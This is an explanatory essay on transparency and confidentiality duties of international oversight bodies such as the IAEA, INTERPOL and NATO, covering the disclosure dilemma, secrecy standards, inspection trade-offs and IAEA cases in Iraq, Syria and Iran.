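# Transparency obligations for international bodies that oversee powerful technologies

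## What openness means for an international oversight body

An oversight body is an institution that checks whether others follow the rules on a dangerous activity. Some are national, and others belong to many governments. Among the international ones, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical factories, the World Health Organization (WHO) tracks outbreaks of disease, and newer bodies assess advanced artificial intelligence. Transparency means making information about the body's rules, decisions, evidence or performance available to people outside it. Its transparency duties conflict with promises of secrecy, because governments and companies let inspectors into reactors and laboratories on the understanding that the inspectors will keep what they see confidential.

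In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which the IAEA had under inspection. Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector, doubted that the inspections could have caught Iraq making plutonium for a bomb. The year before, he had warned the American mission to the agency that Iraq planned to build a nuclear weapon. The public learned of his views only after he resigned so that he could testify before the US Senate, according to JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms* (1981). Sigvard Eklund, the agency's head, maintained that inspectors or French technicians on the site would detect any cheating "with very high probability", according to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* (1981).

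Outsiders had little evidence for deciding which of the two men was right. Richter had not seen the site himself. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, the published version of his statement, he noted that Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976. When the IAEA published a defence of its work, it explained that it could go beyond its "very tight rules for protecting safeguards information" in this one case because many details of the reactor were already in print.

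Those rules impose confidentiality, a duty to keep information received from others away from unauthorised readers. Classification is narrower. A government formally marks information as secret on security grounds, and the law then limits who may read it. A body can withhold a great deal of information that was never classified. *Evading Accountability* (Nolen, 2021) found that NATO, the Western military alliance, applies a thirty-year embargo even to documents it never marked as sensitive.

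Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Transparency helps with the explanation but cannot provide the consequences. The International Court of Justice published its judgment in favor of Nicaragua over American support for the contra rebels, but the United States had already withdrawn from the case and later vetoed attempts in the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Similarly, an oversight body could publish every mistake it makes without being accountable to anyone for them.

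### Open to whom, and about what

Four audiences want different things from an oversight body. The inspected party wants to know what the inspectors wrote about it so that it can correct errors. Member states, which fund the body, want to know whether other members are complying. An independent reviewer with clearance to see secrets, such as an auditor or a judge, can check the body's work without publishing the evidence. The fourth audience is the public, which is affected by the results.

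INTERPOL, the international police organisation, treats these audiences very differently. It circulates Red Notices, which ask member countries to find, arrest and extradite a suspect. It issued 13,048 in 2017, and 52,103 were then pending. Every notice goes to the police bureaus of all member countries, and a separate commission audits how the secretariat shares data. The public sees a notice only if the requesting country agrees, even after an arrest. Human rights groups allege that Russia and other states use notices to harass dissidents, and Nolen points out that this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well INTERPOL screens the notices.

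Openness depends as much on what kind of information a body discloses as on who receives it. The five kinds are the body's rules, its decisions and votes, its reasons, its evidence, and its performance and finances. INTERPOL publishes its constitution and its data rules, but it refused to tell the campaign group Fair Trials International more about the guidance its staff use to review a proposed notice. The Security Council publishes its resolutions but little about how it reached them. NATO withholds the results of its investigations into civilian deaths for at least thirty years.

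An international body's reasons for its decisions are often the hardest information to get. David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, described in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2017) how the UN refused to acknowledge responsibility for the cholera outbreak in Haiti. Several sources had told a fellow UN expert that the organisation's lawyers first took a rather different view. That expert could not confirm this because the UN had published none of the legal analyses. Some bodies are fairly open about their performance, however. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, publishes monthly summaries of the information requests it receives and the number of appeals.

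### Grounds for withholding

Security, trade secrets and privacy are three of the five grounds that bodies usually rely on when they refuse to disclose information. Security is the most obvious, and Kaye accepts that the IAEA might withhold some details of nuclear inspections for that reason. Trade secrets matter wherever inspectors enter a private plant, but this exception is easy to extend too far. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) also withholds commercial information if disclosing it would harm the UNDP's own financial interests, which Kaye thinks is too broad. The privacy exception protects staff, patients and witnesses.

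Whether deliberations should be confidential is more contested. Officials argue that they would write less frankly if outsiders could read their drafts, and governments make the same case for their exchanges with an international body. World Resources Institute's *UNEP's New Access to Information Policy Falls Short of True Transparency* criticised a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) clause that let staff refuse to release communications with member states that concerned an exchange of ideas. Kaye wants a presumption of disclosure, so that the public can read the analyses and assumptions behind a decision, including the legal ones.

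The remaining ground for secrecy covers information that would help someone cause harm, such as a method for making a pathogen spread more easily. Unlike a state secret, such information is dangerous regardless of which country's rival reads it. Publishing it makes it available to people who would misuse it, and the body cannot undo this later.

Damage to reputation does not belong on this list, but some disclosure rules include it. Under INTERPOL's data rules, any future disclosure policy must require the consent of the country that supplied the data (a version of the third-party rule, common among intelligence services) and must avoid harm to the image of INTERPOL or its members. Evidence that a government had misused Red Notices would meet neither condition.

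National security has the most developed standards for how serious a harm must be to justify secrecy and who has to prove it. In June 2013 a group of organisations and experts issued the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information*, better known as the Tshwane Principles. They are non-binding guidance for people who write and apply secrecy laws. Under the harm test in Principle 3, which Open Society Justice Initiative's *New Principles Address the Balance between National Security and the Public's Right* reproduces, a government may keep information secret only if its release would create "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm" to a legitimate national security interest. An official therefore has to name a harm more serious than embarrassment.

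A public-interest test then weighs that harm against the value of disclosure. The drafters decided in advance that governments must always disclose information about serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. They also applied the test to leaks. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Fact Sheet*, a state should consider prosecuting a leaker only if the risk of significant harm overrides the public interest in disclosure. A minister cannot settle the question just by certifying that disclosure would be harmful. *Classified Information*, which quotes this principle, adds that nearly all freedom-of-information systems put the burden of proof on the authority that refuses disclosure.

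Applying the Tshwane tests to the Osirak secrets would have given different results from a blanket rule. The layout of the fuel store might well have qualified for protection. Withholding the inspectors' nationality and the notice they gave before a visit would have been much harder to defend, since Iraq already knew both. However, the tests assume that a state is guarding its own secrets. An international body mostly holds other people's secrets, and it may be unable to tell whether a government is exaggerating the harm from disclosure.

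### Where the duty to disclose comes from

A founding treaty could give individuals a right to see an oversight body's records. Nolen thinks states are unlikely to agree to this, because they would have to define the right, set up a tribunal to hear claims, and stay in the treaty even after a disclosure had hurt them. Treaties that establish inspectorates tend to set out duties of confidentiality instead.

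Most existing transparency duties come from internal policies. In February 2013, UNEP's governing council asked the executive director to establish a written access-to-information policy, which sets rules for how outsiders can request documents. He issued an interim version in June 2014, according to UNEP's *Access to information*. A body can adopt this kind of policy quickly, but it can weaken it just as quickly because it writes its own rules.

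Human rights law provides a broader but less certain basis for openness. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to seek and receive information regardless of frontiers, and the UN committee that interprets the covenant reads this as covering records that public bodies hold. Many lawyers respond that the covenant binds states but does not strictly bind the organisations they create. Centre for Law and Democracy (2025) replies that when states set up an agency to do some of their work, the agency should take on their information duties too. Kaye adds that states must at least not obstruct people who seek information from such agencies. These are good arguments for adopting a transparency policy, but they don't give a journalist whose request has failed anywhere to appeal.

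National freedom-of-information laws are of little help in getting records from international bodies, although RIMPA's *Access to Information* (2025) counts 139 countries that have such laws. Nolen used the American law to ask the Department of Defense for a record held by the NATO mission in Afghanistan, which an American general commanded. The department answered that NATO records held by American personnel are not records of a US agency. The Justice Department told him much the same about INTERPOL.

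Such refusals rest on immunity, the rule that national courts may not exercise power over an international organisation. NATO's archives are inviolable under a 1951 agreement, so a court cannot order anyone to open them, and the United States has given INTERPOL's records similar protection by executive order. This protection is justified because without it, the courts of the country where a body has its headquarters could expose every other member's secrets. But it also makes disclosure depend, arbitrarily, on which organisation holds a record. The same officer commanded both the American and the NATO forces in Afghanistan from 2008. After an American airstrike hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the US military released a redacted investigation report under the Freedom of Information Act. Nobody could have used that law to obtain a NATO report on the same event. An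 outsider cannot turn to an international court either, because none has jurisdiction over disputes between NATO or INTERPOL and people who do not work for them.

### What the UN's own expert found

Because recourse to the courts is unavailable, openness depends on the policies that organisations write for themselves. Kaye asked for evidence on these policies and heard from sixteen organisations. Ten had a formal policy, two were drafting one, one relied on a collection of separate rules and three had nothing. This overstates how common formal policies are, because dozens of other organisations never replied, including the UN Secretariat, the central administration in New York. The online list of submissions (UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, 2017) includes none from the IAEA, the OPCW or the WHO.

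Kaye set out seven elements of an adequate policy:

1. The public and civil society groups take part in drafting and revising it.
2. The body publishes what people are likely to need without waiting for requests, in a form they can search.
3. One binding set of rules covers the whole organisation, and anyone may ask for information without giving a reason.
4. The exceptions are specific. Staff who refuse must show that disclosure would probably harm a legitimate interest, and they must release the information anyway if the public interest outweighs the harm.
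5. An independent body hears appeals, and its decisions bind the organisation.
6. The organisation trains its staff, reports on how it handles requests and reviews the policy regularly.
7. An independent office protects staff who report wrongdoing, and those who retaliate against them face penalties.

Even the better policies have gaps. At UNDP, a four-member panel that includes one member from a non-governmental organisation reviews refusals within thirty days, but it only makes recommendations, and the head of the programme decides. UNESCO, the UN agency that promotes access to information worldwide, had no public-interest override in its own policy. The World Bank did better, with a second stage of appeal heard by outside experts. Kaye cites the explanation that financial institutions lead because campaigners watch them closely and member states want to know where their money goes.

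Kaye argues that there is "no principled reason" for international organisations to adopt weaker disclosure policies than states do. He rejects a general exemption for information that member states supply, because it could become a major loophole. That seems right for a development agency. It is harder to apply to an inspectorate, which gets most of its information from states and companies. A blanket exemption would leave little for the policy to cover, but a narrow one might lead states and companies to supply less, a problem scholars call the disclosure dilemma. Kaye's test requires proof, case by case, that disclosure would cause harm. This is a workable middle position only if someone outside the body can check the proof.

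Little had changed six years later. In *Most UN Agencies Lack Access to Information Policies, Survey Finds* (Inter Press Service, 2023), the journalist Toby McIntosh reported a survey by Eye on Global Transparency, which found that 13 of 27 UN bodies had an access-to-information policy. The UN Industrial Development Organization had adopted one in 2021 but had not put it on its website. Independent appeals were still uncommon. McIntosh himself had been waiting four months for a decision on an appeal to the UN Environment Programme, well past its target of 60 working days.

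The Secretariat was among the 14. In 2018 its top communications official said it would like a "rigorous" policy, but a year later it said it had no plans for one. Global Issues' *A Proposal for a UN Freedom of Information Act Never Got Off* (2023) reported that a longstanding proposal for a UN freedom of information act had made no progress, largely because the General Assembly had not acted. There is no sign of a change since. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Bulletins (SGBs)* lists the bulletins that contain the organisation's main internal rules. The four from 2024 include a data protection and privacy policy but nothing on public access, though an access policy could take another form. As far as the public record shows, the Secretariat has rules for classifying documents and protecting personal data, but still no procedure for members of the public to request documents.

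## Why secrecy can help or harm oversight: the theories and the evidence

States and companies often hold the best evidence that someone has broken an international rule, but often keep it to themselves. In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries stop or punish Pakistan, but withheld it. In the mid-1990s the United States helped set up and fund a tribunal on war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, then refused to share what it knew about the leaders behind them. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson attribute such withholding to a "disclosure dilemma" and argue in detail for solving it by letting international bodies keep secrets.

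### The disclosure dilemma

In this argument, an inspectorate working alone may miss violations because rule-breakers hide them. A state with spies and satellites may detect them, as may a firm that has lost sales to a subsidised rival. Those who know of a violation would often gain by disclosing it, because the evidence could bring penalties on a rival or clear their own name. Carnegie and Carson call this gain the incrimination benefit.

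Publication can also carry an adaptation cost, when other people change their behaviour in ways that hurt whoever disclosed the information. After Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, Bosnian Serbs destroyed the graves. Publishing an intercepted telephone call prompts the target to use another line, and a human source who is exposed may go to prison or die. In a trade dispute with the European Union, South Korea refused to give details of its shipbuilders' costs because rival yards could have used them. Carnegie and Carson point out that outsiders could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a breach.

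Publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details seldom works. A summary is not enough for prosecutors to indict a general or for peacekeepers to check the claim. The state making the accusation nearly always has a stake in the result, so people who cannot see the evidence suspect manipulation. Sharing the details privately with friendly states does little when action needs many votes. In Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but need the support of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board. Without some other way to use the evidence, the state usually stays silent.

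An international body that can keep secrets lets a state share sensitive evidence without publishing it. The state gives the evidence to a few officials, who compare it with information from other sources and then publish a conclusion without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson compare such a body to a bank vault, whereas earlier scholars had described international organisations as conveyor belts that carry information to everyone. Such a body needs rules on who may read what, secure storage and penalties for leaks, but its security doesn't have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's systems. Most governments still could not, so handing over evidence remained much less damaging than publishing it.

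The Yugoslav tribunal eventually set up a system for keeping sensitive information secret. It heard more witnesses in closed session and gave states new assurances that it would protect the information they supplied. American intelligence then helped the prosecutor indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević.

### What the tests found

Carnegie and Carson tested the theory by studying organisations before and after a change in how well they protected secrets. If the theory is right, better protection should lead states to share more, particularly about their rivals, and cheating should become rarer. They applied this test to the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), and the nuclear chapter of their book, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), covers the same case. They collected new data on the intelligence states gave the agency and examined all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found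 that stronger protection led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

The book extends the argument to trade, war crimes and foreign investment. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the book reports that almost half of the 106 organisations studied have some process for handling sensitive information. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), new confidentiality rules led members to disclose more business information. Trade also increased in the sectors where firms have the most sensitive information to protect.

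The nuclear result fits the theory, but the timing makes the cause hard to isolate. The IAEA began to accept intelligence from its members in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme. The Cold War had just ended, and Carnegie and Carson themselves argue that this created the political room for reform. Either event could have made governments more willing to share intelligence, regardless of how well the agency protected it. Secrecy is also hard to measure, because researchers cannot count perfectly kept secrets and nobody outside a government knows what it chose to withhold.

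Some of the book's evidence comes from a change in the opposite direction, when leaks and a crisis of legitimacy weakened the confidentiality of a body that arbitrates disputes between foreign investors and states. This makes coincidence a less convincing explanation. The review reports that more openness about how disputes reach an organisation can harm its ability to uphold the rules. Together, the cases make it likely that states respond to confidentiality protections, but they are weaker evidence for how much cheating the extra information prevents.

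Carnegie and Carson accept that when officials judge evidence most member states cannot see, the risk of corruption and unaccountable judgments rises. Secrecy also gives power to whoever supplies the intelligence. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and the agency has consequently looked harder at countries such as Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan. Carnegie and Carson respond that a body can assess evidence fairly even when the supply is lopsided. That is true of the cases its staff examine, but they may never examine a country whose allies hold the evidence.

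Governments are unlikely to let the body collect its own intelligence, because a spying service that answers to everyone could one day spy on them. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

Carnegie and Carson make a more radical case against publicity in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that exposing violations can weaken a rule, because governments learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Enforcers who understand this danger expose violations selectively. This is a plausible description of how governments behave, but it would be dangerous as advice to an oversight body, because it could justify concealing any serious finding, and a government shielding an ally could use the same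 reasoning.

### How much inspection a state can accept

The disclosure dilemma concerns secrets that someone brings to an oversight body. Inspectors also see secrets during their work, including many unrelated to the agreement they are checking. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this exposure is the main obstacle to limiting weapons by agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other could respond with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own. Both would save money if the first did not arm and the second did not respond. A deal that relies on inspection has to meet two conditions, which they call the transparency requirement and the security requirement. The first sets a minimum level of inspection, because inspectors must be likely enough to catch secret arming that the state is better off not trying it. The second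 sets a maximum, because inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a deal can become impossible. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch cheating. Suppose the inspected state gains 40 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 60 points if it is caught. The state has no expected gain from cheating when 60*p* ≥ 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be at least 0.4.

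For the inspecting state, suppose keeping the deal is worth 50 points and attacking is worth 20 points plus the military advantage gained from inspections. At a civilian plant with few other secrets, let that advantage be 50*p*, where *p* is the share of cheating that inspections catch. The inspecting state keeps the deal as long as 20 + 50*p* ≤ 50, so *p* can be at most 0.6. Any inspection system that catches between 40 and 60 per cent of cheating will satisfy both sides.

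If the work instead takes place on a military base, where inspectors would also learn about its defences, the advantage doubles to 100*p*. The inspecting state now keeps the deal only if 20 + 100*p* ≤ 50, so *p* can be at most 0.3. Deterring cheating still requires *p* to be at least 0.4, so no level of inspection works. A more valuable weapon can have the same effect even at the civilian plant, as the last row of the table shows.

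| Invented case | Gain from undetected cheating | Military advantage from inspection | Minimum *p* | Maximum *p* | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian plant | 40 | 50*p* | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Military base | 40 | 100*p* | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Civilian plant, more valuable weapon | 140 | 50*p* | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |

In Coe and Vaynman's own model, the states face these choices repeatedly, with no end date, and the inspecting state can offer the other a share of what both save. In this model, if inspection reveals nothing of military use, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

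Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. But they failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Military and civilian aviation were hard to tell apart. This problem is common, since almost all technology has both military and civilian uses to some degree, as *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes. Inspections could have settled the matter, but Britain refused them. Its Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which its head called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that the country was safe only as long as other countries did not know.

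In the first talks on American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The later talks, which led to the treaty eliminating these missiles, settled on narrower access, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. Their conclusion is a reason not to take claims of harm from disclosure at face value, since the Soviet government itself had believed an exaggerated version of the danger for years.

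Coe and Vaynman have good documentary evidence that officials worried about this trade-off, but its overall importance is less certain. The arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off caused only some unknown part of that spending. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before verification matters. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and finds that political upheaval in a rival state can make a deal more likely, because it leaves the other side less sure that the rival will cheat. If this is right, governments can change their minds about inspectors even when their military secrets stay the same.

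In this argument, transparency means what one state learns about another, so a treaty could meet both requirements even if the public never saw its inspection reports. The argument still applies to public openness, because publishing a report gives its contents to every potential attacker and so reduces how much inspection a state can safely accept. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Such a body would serve as Carnegie and Carson's vault, and it would work only if both sides trusted its staff.

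### When a committee's debates became public

Officials also defend secrecy by saying that they argue more honestly in private. Researchers had an unusual chance to test this claim at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members believed that nobody kept a word-for-word record. In October 1993, as Congress pressed the Federal Reserve for more openness, members learned that it had transcripts going back to 1976. The committee soon agreed to publish transcripts after a delay of about five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said before and after they knew that outsiders would eventually see every word.

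Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to identify when members voiced disagreement with the interest rate that chairman Alan Greenspan proposed. In *The FOMC* (2005), Meade had found a disagreement rate of around 30 per cent in the committee's discussions, but 7.5 per cent in its formal votes. She and Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice dissent after 1993. They attribute this to concern for reputation, since a member who disagrees on the record and turns out to be wrong looks badly informed.

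Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used software that sorts text into topics to analyse the 149 meetings of Greenspan's chairmanship, from 1987 to 2006. They mainly compared newer members with longer-serving ones, on the theory that newcomers have more to prove and should react more strongly to publicity. This comparison helps separate the effect of publication from other changes that affected the whole committee in 1993, such as the state of the economy.

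Newcomers reacted by bringing more data and covering a wider range of topics when the committee discussed the economy, which suggests that they had prepared harder. But they engaged less in the debate and conformed more when it turned to the interest rate. To weigh these effects, the researchers measured how much each member's topics later appeared in colleagues' remarks. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

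Both studies found that publicity made some members more cautious, but they reached different conclusions about the effect on the discussion as a whole. Meade and Stasavage found that open disagreement fell. Hansen and his colleagues examined what members contributed and whether others took it up. Influence is an imperfect sign of quality, because colleagues may take up a well-prepared point that is wrong. Neither result shows whether the committee set better interest rates after 1993.

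An inspectorate only partly resembles the Federal Reserve's policy committee under Greenspan. The committee's members mostly discussed the same staff forecasts, and publishing their transcripts did not risk exposing any foreign government's spies. The five-year delay also removed much of the commercial value of what they had said. An inspectorate's most sensitive material comes from states and companies that can stop supplying it, and some of it, such as a nuclear plant's layout, may still need protection after five years. The Federal Reserve studies are a better guide to the governing boards and expert panels of oversight bodies, where named people argue about evidence that all of them have read. Even there, delegates may fear punishment by their own governments more than embarrassment, so publicity could inhibit discussion more than it did at the Federal Reserve.

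### The case for openness

The main argument for openness is that outsiders catch errors. People inside an organisation share the same files and often the same assumptions. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and Coe and Vaynman note that this conclusion was based almost entirely on presumption. Some analysts had offered an innocent explanation for Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, but senior officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Publishing the grounds for the agencies' conclusion would have let independent experts see how weak they were.

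Openness also makes it harder for a powerful member or an industry to capture a body, or bend it to its own interests. *Book Review* (2014), which covers a scholarly volume on transparency in international law, summarises a chapter that found too much room for secrecy at the World Bank even after reforms. According to the chapter, the financial industry finds ways to lobby such institutions despite the secrecy. Secrecy then mostly keeps out people who cannot afford a lobbyist. If an inspectorate published who asked for each investigation, or how members voted on it, outsiders could see whether a few states were steering the inspectorate.

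Finally, people are more likely to believe a finding if they can see how a body reached it. The volume's chapter on the WTO argues that more transparency could strengthen the organisation's legitimacy and might improve its results. The same reasoning applies to inspectorates. Carnegie Endowment (2012) described a renewed debate inside the IAEA over how it should decide whether states were complying, two decades after the agency began to rely less on its own field inspections. Others can examine the method behind an inspector's on-site measurement, but not the method behind a tip from a foreign intelligence service.

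Defenders of secrecy have a serious answer to all three arguments. The most important errors may lie in the secret evidence, and outsiders cannot find them if staff have removed that evidence from the report. Publishing the evidence might expose a mistake, but those who supplied it might then stop sharing. Public records of votes and debates could encourage delegates to perform for audiences at home or settle their disagreements privately beforehand. Carnegie and Carson also think a body can earn trust through technical expertise and a record of confirming information from several sources and rejecting what is faulty.

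The best reply to Carnegie and Carson's case for secrecy is their own definition of sensitive information, which covers only facts whose wide release would let someone adapt in a harmful way. The definition excludes information that rivals already have, and it may exclude old information. It also excludes most of a body's rules, voting records, methods and accounts. Carnegie and Carson observe that the World Bank and the IAEA opened up archives and deliberations during the same period in which they strengthened their protection for sensitive material, so a body can do both. The disclosure dilemma therefore justifies keeping the evidence supplied to a body confidential, but not keeping the rest of its work secret.

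An independent reviewer with clearance could catch some of the errors an oversight body makes in secret and report them to the public. Governments' selective sharing of information is harder to remedy, because even a reviewer who reads every file the body holds cannot see what a government decided not to send.

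## The International Atomic Energy Agency: who sees the results of inspections

The IAEA's safeguards department checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In January 2023 its inspectors took environmental samples at Fordow, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran had declared enrichment to 60 per cent, but some particles in the samples had reached 83.7 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual in weapons.

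At first, few people could see that result. Inspectors' notes and samples go only to staff who need them for safeguards work. Several of the laboratories that analyse the samples belong to member governments, but all of them receive the samples under a code number and do not know which country they came from. Evaluators in Vienna then compare the results with the country's own declarations. The agency must also report its results and conclusions to the inspected state. When asked about the particles, Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations" in the enrichment process.

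The next readers are the 35 governments on the Board of Governors, which supervises the agency. Rafael Grossi, the director general, reported the particles to the Board on 28 February in a restricted document. In practice such a document reaches every member state, because the agency posts it on an internal website for members, according to *Iran to legally pursue leak of IAEA confidential report, envoy says*, by Iran's state news agency, IRNA. Senior staff also brief delegations in private. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (EEAS, 2026), the European Union thanked the head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, for one such briefing. The public sees the report last, and only if the Board decides to release it.

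The public heard about the Fordow particles much sooner than that, when Bloomberg News reported them on 19 February, nine days before Grossi told the Board. The agency would confirm only that it was discussing recent results with Iran. People who read only the first news stories missed Iran's explanation, which was in Grossi's report, and the agency's statement to the Board in May that it had no further questions about the particles for the time being.

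### The confidentiality rules

Article VII.F of the agency's Statute, its founding treaty, bars staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work. The ban is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so inspectors can tell their superiors what they find. IRNA (2021) quoted the article to support an Iranian complaint that the agency's reports were too detailed.

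A broader ban covers the whole agency. It comes from paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the agency's model since the early 1970s for inspection agreements with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The agency may not publish what it learns through inspections or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It may, however, give specific information to the Board and safeguards staff, but only as much as the agency needs to do its job. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material under inspection if the Board approves and the countries concerned agree.

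Under paragraph 5, everything inspectors learn starts out confidential, even if releasing it would hurt no one, because the paragraph has no harm test like the one in the Tshwane Principles.

Under paragraph 8 of the same model, a country can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises and let inspectors study it there. American nuclear companies that want this treatment must apply to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), identify the document and give full reasons. The NRC then weighs their competitive position against America's promise to cooperate with the agency. Governments do not have to give the agency any such justification for secrets covered by paragraph 5.

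The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997 in response to Iraq's hidden weapons programme, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Governments wanted more protection in return. During the 1996 negotiations, according to the IAEA's record, the Board's chairman called for a balance between the agency's need for information and states' need to protect their legitimate interests. Article 15 therefore requires a "stringent regime" against disclosure, which must include employment conditions for staff and procedures for alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

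These provisions are promises to governments. A state that suspects a leak can complain to the agency and the Board, but no provision gives members of the public the right to request a document.

### What the annual report leaves out in public

Each year the agency sends the Board a Safeguards Implementation Report on the previous year's inspections. The full report is restricted. The agency publishes only the part called the Safeguards Statement and some background.

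The Statement groups countries by the type of agreement they have and gives a conclusion for each group. For many countries with an Additional Protocol, the agency concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For countries with only the basic agreement, it concludes that the material they declared remained in peaceful use, which leaves open whether they have hidden other material. A reader can find out which conclusion applies to a particular country, such as Japan or Brazil. The restricted report gives more detail on how the work went, including the difficulties inspectors met and the inspection goals they missed.

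This gap matters most for countries that attract little attention. The Agency reports separately on Iran several times a year, and the Board usually releases those reports. For most other countries, the public gets only the Statement, so outsiders cannot tell a thorough inspection from a superficial one that reached the same conclusion.

### Syria: intelligence that came after the bombs

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. The United States believed the building was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, but did not give the agency its evidence until April 2008. The evidence included photographs taken inside the building before the raid. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the director general, publicly deplored the delay and criticised Israel for using force before the agency could check the claim.

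By the time inspectors reached the site in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. The agency thought this unlikely, and Syria refused further visits. In May 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action.

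Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma explains only part of this delay. By 2007 the agency already had a working channel for secret intelligence. American officials said they kept quiet after the raid because publicity might have provoked Syria to retaliate. Giving inspectors the evidence before the raid could have warned Syria and made an attack harder to justify while the inspectors investigated. Better confidentiality rules would not have removed either reason for keeping quiet. Earlier disclosure might have led to an inspection of the intact building, although Syria could have refused that too.

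### Iran: documents the accused could not read

In 2005 the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. By late 2011 the agency had more than a thousand pages of this material, as well as information from more than ten countries. It asked Iran to respond but could show Iran only some of the evidence. Some suppliers refused to let the agency hand over copies, and it had been allowed to see other documents but not keep them.

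Iran called the documents forgeries. The claim could not be dismissed outright, since the agency itself had exposed forged papers about uranium from Niger in 2003. ElBaradei asked the suppliers to let Iran have copies and complained that their restrictions made it harder to question Iran in detail. The suppliers had a reason to refuse, because a genuine document can reveal who copied it. But an innocent government could not have shown that a document was forged without seeing it.

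In his November 2011 report, Amano judged the information "overall, credible", partly because it came from many sources and was consistent with what the agency had found itself. This was a reasonable test, but readers had to trust the agency's judgement of how independent those sources were.

Iran still raises the same objection. In 2024 it complained that the agency had no authentic evidence for its claims about undeclared nuclear sites, according to a note published by IRNA (2024). A year later, Tehran Times' *IAEA report built on fabricated espionage data by Israel* reported that Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, had objected that the agency relied on "third-party" information, often from spies. Kamalvandi acknowledged that inspectors had detected traces of uranium but suggested that saboteurs had planted them. Iran can contest a physical sample with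 its own measurements and witnesses, so a sample is much fairer evidence against it than a document it cannot read.

### The secret arrangement at Parchin

Parchin is a military site where the agency suspected Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. In July 2015, as Iran and six powers concluded a nuclear deal, the agency and Iran agreed separately on how to resolve such suspicions. The arrangement for Parchin was confidential. In August the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the arrangement, under which Iranians would take samples at the site themselves.

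The US Congress was reviewing the nuclear deal, and opponents there used the draft to argue against it. Amano replied that he was "disturbed" by suggestions that the agency had handed its inspections to Iran, but that he was legally obliged not to publish the arrangement. In September he confirmed that Iranian staff had taken the samples. He said the agency had overseen the process and could vouch for the samples' authenticity.

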